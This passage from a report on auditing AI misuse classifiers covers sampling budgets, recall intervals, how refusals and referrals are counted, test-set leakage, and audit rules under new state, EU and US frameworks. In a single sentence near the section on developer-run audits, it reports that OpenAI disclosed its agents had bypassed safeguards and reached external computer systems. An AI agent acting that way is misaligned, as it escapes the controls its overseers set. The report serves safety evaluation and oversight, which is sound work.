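7. Have reviewers label the requests without seeing the classifier's score or decision. Second readings should include requests on which the reviewer and the classifier agreed, because correcting only the disagreements can only raise the classifier's measured accuracy. Some disagreements really are labelling errors. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş read eight of CASCADE's false positives, chosen at random, and one was an explicit request for software to hijack a vehicle's controls.

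8. Report an interval for each category, both by request and by campaign. The system that Ali and colleagues tested refused none of 288 legitimate plans, but 280 of those plans differed only in the name of a gene. The 95% upper bound on its rate of wrongful refusals is 1.03% if the plans are independent and 63.2% if the units are the three templates behind them.

9. Set a date for the next audit and list the events that would bring it forward. Sensible events include a new classifier version, a new threshold, a new product, and a public jailbreak that gets through. The UK AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* adds a continuous signal of risk after release, for instance from repeated testing or a programme that pays people for jailbreaks. If the estimated risk becomes unacceptable, the developer improves the safeguards or changes the deployment.

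### A plan with 20,000 labels

Suppose the ten million requests in the running example are June's traffic, and the operator trained the classifier on data up to the start of May. The classifier flagged 10,000 requests, 1,000 of them correctly, and missed 500 harmful ones. The auditor doesn't know these totals and has a budget of 20,000 labels, which would take one person about two months at a minute per label. The audit has to test the claims that the classifier catches at least half of all harmful requests and that it misses fewer than 5% of attempts to get help with biological weapons.

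Before people read any requests, a language model from another developer screens the low-scoring ones and marks those that look suspicious. As in the earlier example of this method, it marks 10,030 requests, of which 90 are real misses.

| Group | Requests | Labels | Harmful requests found, on average | Requests each label represents | Estimated harmful total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the classifier | 10,000 | 3,000 | 300 | 3.3 | 1,000 |
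| Passed, with the highest scores | 50,000 | 5,000 | 40 | 10 | 400 |
| Passed with a low score, marked by the second model | 10,030 | 2,000 | 18 | 5 | 90 |
| All other passed requests | 9,929,970 | 8,000 | almost certainly 0 | 1,241 | 0 |
| Curated biological-weapons set | – | 1,000 | – | – | – |
| Second readings | – | 1,000 | – | – | – |

Estimated recall is 1,000 / (1,000 + 400 + 90), or 67%, with a 95% interval of about 61% to 73%. The interval reflects random variation in which requests the auditor drew from the first three groups. Labelling all 10,000 flagged requests would add a third to the budget and narrow the interval by less than half a percentage point at each end, because most of the uncertainty comes from estimating the misses.

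The audit needs to report on the remaining 9.9 million requests separately. Even if all 8,000 labels in this group are harmless, the group could contain about 3,720 misses, which would put recall at 19%. A single harmful label would add 1,241 misses to the estimate and lower estimated recall to 37%.

A single reviewer mistake in that group would have the same effect, so every request marked harmful gets a second reading. If reviewers wrongly mark 0.1% of harmless requests as harmful, this uses about 375 of the 1,000 second readings set aside. The other 625 go to requests marked harmless, mostly flagged or high-scoring ones, where reviewers are most likely to have missed harm.

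The traffic sample can't test the claim about biological weapons because it will probably include only about five requests concerning them, if there are 20 among the 1,500 harmful requests. For the curated set, experts therefore write 100 separate scenarios, each in ten wordings. A scenario counts as missed if any of its wordings gets past the classifier, since an attacker needs only one answer. If the classifier misses no more than one scenario, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is below 5% (4.7% for one miss, 6.2% for two).

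The auditor should also work out how often a good classifier would fail this test. A classifier that misses 1% of scenarios would miss two or more out of 100, and so fail, about 26% of the time. Using 200 scenarios with five wordings each keeps the number of labels the same but allows up to four misses, and the same classifier would then fail about 5% of the time. However, the experts have to think of twice as many scenarios, and five wordings are an easier test than ten. If three people write the whole set, the scenarios may also cluster by author.

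| Claim | Does the plan support it? |
|---|---|
| In June, the classifier wrongly flagged about 0.09% of harmless requests | Yes, to within 0.001 percentage points |
| In June, it caught at least half of all harmful requests | No. The estimate is 67%, but ruling out a recall below 50% would take about 58,000 labels from the last group, all of them harmless |
| It will catch about two thirds of harmful requests in July | Only loosely. If clustering multiplies the variance by four, the interval widens to 54–78%, with no allowance yet for drift or for the last group |
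| It misses fewer than 5% of biological-weapons scenarios like the ones the experts wrote | Yes, if it misses at most one of the 100 |
| It misses fewer than 5% of real requests for help with biological weapons | No, because nobody knows how closely the scenarios resemble real requests |

A static sample also does not measure how well a classifier holds up against attackers who adapt to it.

The plan gives the operator a usable figure for false positives and a good estimate of the misses near the threshold, but it does not establish overall recall, the more important of the two traffic figures. To claim a recall of at least 50%, the operator would need several times as many labels or a better way to sort the low-scoring requests. Moving labels from the flagged group to the last group would help only a little, since even 10,000 labels there could not rule out almost 3,000 misses.

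### Counting referrals and refusals

Recall and the false-positive rate are defined for a classifier that either flags a request or passes it. Many systems have a third outcome, such as referral to a human reviewer, and how an auditor counts it can greatly change both measures.

CASCADE allows, refers or blocks each request. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş ran it on 3,479 attacks and 1,521 harmless texts, and in one configuration it allowed 1,525 of the 5,000 texts, referred 3,424 and blocked 51. Its recall was 94.77% and its false-positive rate 11.70% if referrals and blocks both count as flags, but 0.80% and 1.51% if only blocks count. A developer could report the higher recall with the lower false-positive rate, and each figure would be accurate, even though they rely on different definitions of a flag.

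Neither pair shows how much work the system creates for reviewers. It referred 68.5% of the corpus, but 70% of the items were attacks. It referred 155 of the 1,521 harmless texts, or about 10%. At that rate, it would send reviewers about a million of every ten million ordinary requests.

The researchers then added a language model to review some of the referrals. It turned 1,492 of them into blocks, 1,443 correctly. When only blocks counted as flags, recall rose from 0.80% to 42.28% and the false-positive rate rose from 1.51% to 4.73%. When referrals also counted, neither rate changed, so an auditor using that convention would have concluded that the new stage had no effect.

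All 23 wrongful blocks in the first configuration, which had the lower false-positive rate of 1.51%, came from a component meant to check a tool's output. The software had run it on the first 100 characters of the input instead. Most of the blocked inputs contained words such as "password", and one was a question about how to reset a forgotten password. The 1.51% therefore reflects that component's word list, not how well CASCADE detects attacks.

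Refusals cause a similar problem when the classifier is a prompted language model. Ali and colleagues asked Claude models to judge the protein sequences of 482 toxins, used as safe stand-ins for dangerous proteins, and 362 harmless controls. Claude Opus 4.8 declined to judge 368 of the toxins and 24 of the controls. The study reports results with refusals left out and with refusals counted as flags. The table adds the other ways of counting refusals, calculated from the published counts. Each cell gives recall, then the false-positive rate.

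| System and undecided outcome | Left out | Counted as flags | Counted as passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CASCADE, referrals | 13.3%, 1.7% | 94.8%, 11.7% | 0.8%, 1.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, refusals | 28.1%, 1.5% | 83.0%, 8.0% | 6.6%, 1.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, refusals | 2.4%, 0% | 83.2%, 37.6% | 0.4%, 0% |

Excluding the cases a model declined to judge is the hardest choice to defend, because the models declined far more often on toxins than on the harmless control proteins. The remaining cases are not a fair sample of either group. Counting refusals as flags makes the two Claude models look equally good at catching toxins, but Sonnet also declined to judge more than a third of the controls.

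How to count refusals and referrals depends on what the deployed system does. If it blocks every request the model refuses to judge, a refusal counts as a flag. If a reviewer sees a referral only after the user has received an answer, the referral counts as a pass for preventing harm, though it may still help the operator ban the account. An auditor should choose the convention in the first step and publish the number of requests that ended in each outcome, so that readers can apply a different one. Technical failures need their own row because they are not evidence of how the model judges requests. In a smaller test, Ali and colleagues captured no response from DeepSeek's model for 65 of 200 sequences.

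### The UK institute's principles and Kaur's template

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps for developers:

1. State what the safeguards must prevent, which attackers they must stop, and what the developer assumes.
2. Describe the safeguards. Some keep users from getting harmful help, some keep dangerous users off the system, and some make sure that the others keep working.
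3. Gather evidence that they work, for example from red-teaming or tests on existing datasets, and have third parties either collect it or assess it.
4. Plan regular reassessment, because new jailbreaks will appear.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, share the reasoning with outside reviewers, and perhaps publish a redacted version.

The steps treat the classifier as one of several safeguards, so a mediocre recall may be acceptable if account bans stop most offenders soon afterwards. They also end with a decision that the developer has to justify. A statistical protocol can easily leave out both of these. However, the institute's summary sets no sample size, trial unit or margin of error, and doesn't mention false positives. Its example requirement is that safeguards "must prevent" malicious cyberattacks, so an auditor has no miss rate to test against.

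In the institute's later example of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy, an imaginary developer uses red-teaming to estimate how much effort it takes to get around the safeguards. The developer then uses a model to convert that effort into an estimate of how much misuse the safeguards deter. This estimate is closer to what an operator wants to know than a miss rate is, but it also depends on estimates of how many people would try and how easily they would give up.

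Kaur's template for red-team tests that find no harm is much more specific about statistics. For each harm category, a developer fills in 22 fields, including the trial unit, the exact number of trials and harmful results, the number of responses per prompt, ρ, the effective sample size, and an upper bound that allows for clustering. Another field is for the strongest claim that the test supports. Kaur looked at nine public documents from leading developers and found only one harm rate with an exact numerator and denominator. None of the documents reported how far the trials were clustered.

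The template also includes a rule for how strong the evidence must be. Let *L* be the cost of releasing an unsafe system divided by the cost of an unnecessary delay, and let *O* be the odds, before testing, that the system is unsafe. Releasing it is worthwhile only if the odds after testing are at most 1/*L*, so the test has to multiply the odds by no more than

τ = 1 / (*L* × *O*)

If an unsafe release is 100 times as bad as a delay and the starting odds are even, the threshold τ is 0.01. Suppose an unsafe system fails on 1% of prompts and a safe one on 0.5%. Reaching the threshold then takes 915 independent prompts without a failure. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, it takes 9,204 prompts. The rule requires the operator to state its assumptions about how bad each outcome is, but two honest people could choose values of *L* that differ by a factor of a thousand.

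Kaur wrote the template for tests of a model's answers, so it has no fields for false positives, the classifier's threshold or the dates of the test, which a classifier audit needs. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş end their audit with a ten-item checklist that covers some of these gaps. Its items include how each outcome maps to a flag or a pass, the share of cases referred, how the developer chose the threshold and on which data, and results with duplicates removed. An auditor who used both documents would still have to add the test dates, the sampling weights and the reviewers' error rates.

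### Traffic samples or expert testing

An auditor with a fixed budget has to divide it between sampling traffic and paying experts to attack the classifier. Kaur's measurements support spending on traffic. Kaur compared two widely used benchmarks of harmful prompts with 9,089 real chatbot queries, scoring similarity by shared words. The average similarity was 0.18 among the benchmark prompts but only 0.057 between benchmark prompts and real queries. A good result on such benchmarks is therefore weak evidence of how well a classifier works on ordinary traffic.

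But real attacks don't look like ordinary traffic either, so the benchmarks could still resemble them. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that would settle this, and thinks building one should take priority over enlarging the benchmarks. A provider's logs contain real attacks, but very few of the most serious kind, as the five biological requests in the worked plan show. Experts can look directly for the weaknesses that matter most, but their results can't be converted into a share of real misuse, because nobody knows how likely a real attacker is to try the same thing.

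How an audit should split its budget between traffic sampling and experts depends mainly on how common the harm is. For fraud or routine cybercrime, a traffic sample can find enough cases to measure recall. Biological weapons cases are too rare for that, so most of the money should go to experts. Measuring false positives requires a traffic sample in either case.

### Auditor access and user privacy

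An outside auditor has to read private conversations, nearly all of them harmless, to check recall on real traffic. Linking attempts from the same campaign often requires account data as well, which makes the intrusion worse. A developer can avoid this problem by testing on synthetic prompts, as Anthropic did with its nuclear classifier, but then the auditor can't estimate how much real misuse gets through.

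An audit can be designed to limit what the auditor sees. The auditor chooses the random numbers that select the sample, the provider's staff remove names and replace account details with codes, and reviewers read the requests on the provider's own computers. This protects users reasonably well, but the auditor has to trust the provider to apply the selection honestly and link accounts correctly. Removing personal details can also hide harm. A request to find out where a woman lives looks less suspicious if the reviewer can't see that an earlier message called her the user's ex-wife.

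The AI Security Institute accepts that developers need not share commercially sensitive details of their safeguards with everyone involved. But an auditor needs at least the classifier's version, threshold and scores, because without them nobody can confirm that the audited classifier is the one users face.

### Developer-run or independent audits

Developers know their systems best and can see every record. CASCADE's developers, for example, found that the first published version of their paper had reported one component's results as those of the whole system, and that the second had wrongly concluded that overlap between the test corpus and the system's reference texts didn't inflate the scores. An outsider with only the published description could hardly have found either error. But the developers found both errors only after publication, and a company with a product to sell would have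 less reason to publish such corrections.

Kaur argues that better methods don't remove the conflict of interest, and that independent evaluators should above all check whether a test's design can support the developer's claim. According to MLex (2026), policymakers increasingly don't want AI companies to evaluate themselves, particularly after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had bypassed safeguards and reached external computer systems.

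Independent auditors have interests too, especially if the developer chooses and pays them. *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), a November opinion piece on the White House's agreement with AI companies, raises the question of who audits the auditors. Desai's firm sells accredited AI assurance, so it would probably gain from stricter rules on who may do this work.

Sample selection and labelling are probably the most important parts of the audit to make independent of the developer, because a developer who controls them can change the result without leaving much trace. Running the frozen classifier on the chosen requests is easier to verify, so the developer can do it if the auditor reruns a few hundred of them.

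### Publishing or withholding the test set

If a developer can see the test set, the classifier may end up trained on it. CASCADE compares each text with a fixed set of reference examples, and 73% of those examples also appear in the test corpus. Among attacks without a wrapper, it caught 92% of those in the reference set and 83% of the others. The two groups may differ in other ways, but one would expect this gap if some of its detections came from matching texts to their own copies in the reference set. Publishing a test set of biological or cyber prompts could also help people who want to misuse a model.

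Outsiders can't check a hidden test set for mistakes. CASCADE's corpus and records are public, so anyone can confirm that the labels could be inferred from the wrappers. Kaur proposes that independent bodies hold test sets and control access to them, which would let a few people check the data without giving developers a chance to train on it.

An auditor can provide some of the benefit of publication without releasing the text. Ali and colleagues withheld their toxin sequences but published numerical representations of them, with the labels and the groups of related sequences. Recomputing the main result from these files gave a recall of 0.7199, matching the published 0.72. An auditor of a misuse classifier could likewise publish the score, decision, label, weight and campaign code for each request. Readers could then check the arithmetic and try other scoring conventions, though they would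 have to trust the labels. The auditor could also publish a cryptographic digest of the test set, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. Once a new test set has replaced the old one, the auditor could release the harmless part of the old set's text.

### What audit rules require

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large developers of frontier models to undergo independent audits every year. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that similar laws in California and New York have no such requirement. The requirement takes effect on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. In Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, state representative Daniel Didech said that small specialist firms and the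 big accounting firms could already do the audits.

Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* gives the main conditions for audits under the Illinois law. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer must publish a "high-level summary" of the report within 30 days. Auditors must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". This wording leaves sampling and error reporting to the profession, but according to Kaur, the field has no such shared standards for safety evaluations.

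What the audit checks matters more than the missing statistics. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the auditor checks compliance with the Act's requirements for a safety framework, the document in which a developer describes how it manages severe risks. If a developer promises in its framework to run a misuse classifier but sets no recall target, an auditor could find the developer compliant without measuring recall. A yearly audit may also describe a classifier that the developer has since replaced.

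California took a different approach in September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405. According to CIO Dive, SB 813 sets out how outside organisations can verify that AI systems comply with state law, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for independence and transparency. An analysis for the California State Assembly says an earlier version of AB 1405 "neither mandates audits nor prescribes how audits are to be carried out". Before the bill became law, BillTrack50 summarised it as requiring registered auditors to follow widely recognised industry standards and barring them from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. These rules address who does the audit, so a registered auditor could still report a recall figure based on 30 prompts.

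The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, covers risk assessment, safety frameworks, security measures and incident reporting for models that pose systemic risks. A misuse classifier would be one of many safeguards it covers. The EU's most specific rules on classifier accuracy are still those for social media under the Digital Services Act, which require precision and recall but no margin of error.

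The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed with President Trump in September 2026, is closer to the subject of misuse classifiers. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight:

- technical controls and monitoring inside the company, including for cyber, biological and chemical threats
- an internal team that checks whether the controls and detection systems work
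- an independent external auditor or evaluator that checks the same things
- an independent board committee that receives both sets of findings and makes sure that the company fixes any problems

Misuse classifiers are detection systems, so the external auditor's task would naturally include them. But *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary, and Business Standard reports that it does not appoint a common auditor or specify a single testing method. Two companies could therefore both say that an outside auditor had found their classifier effective, one based on 60,000 labelled requests and the other on a week of interviews. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices, and those meetings could produce the first shared rules on sample sizes and error margins for classifiers.
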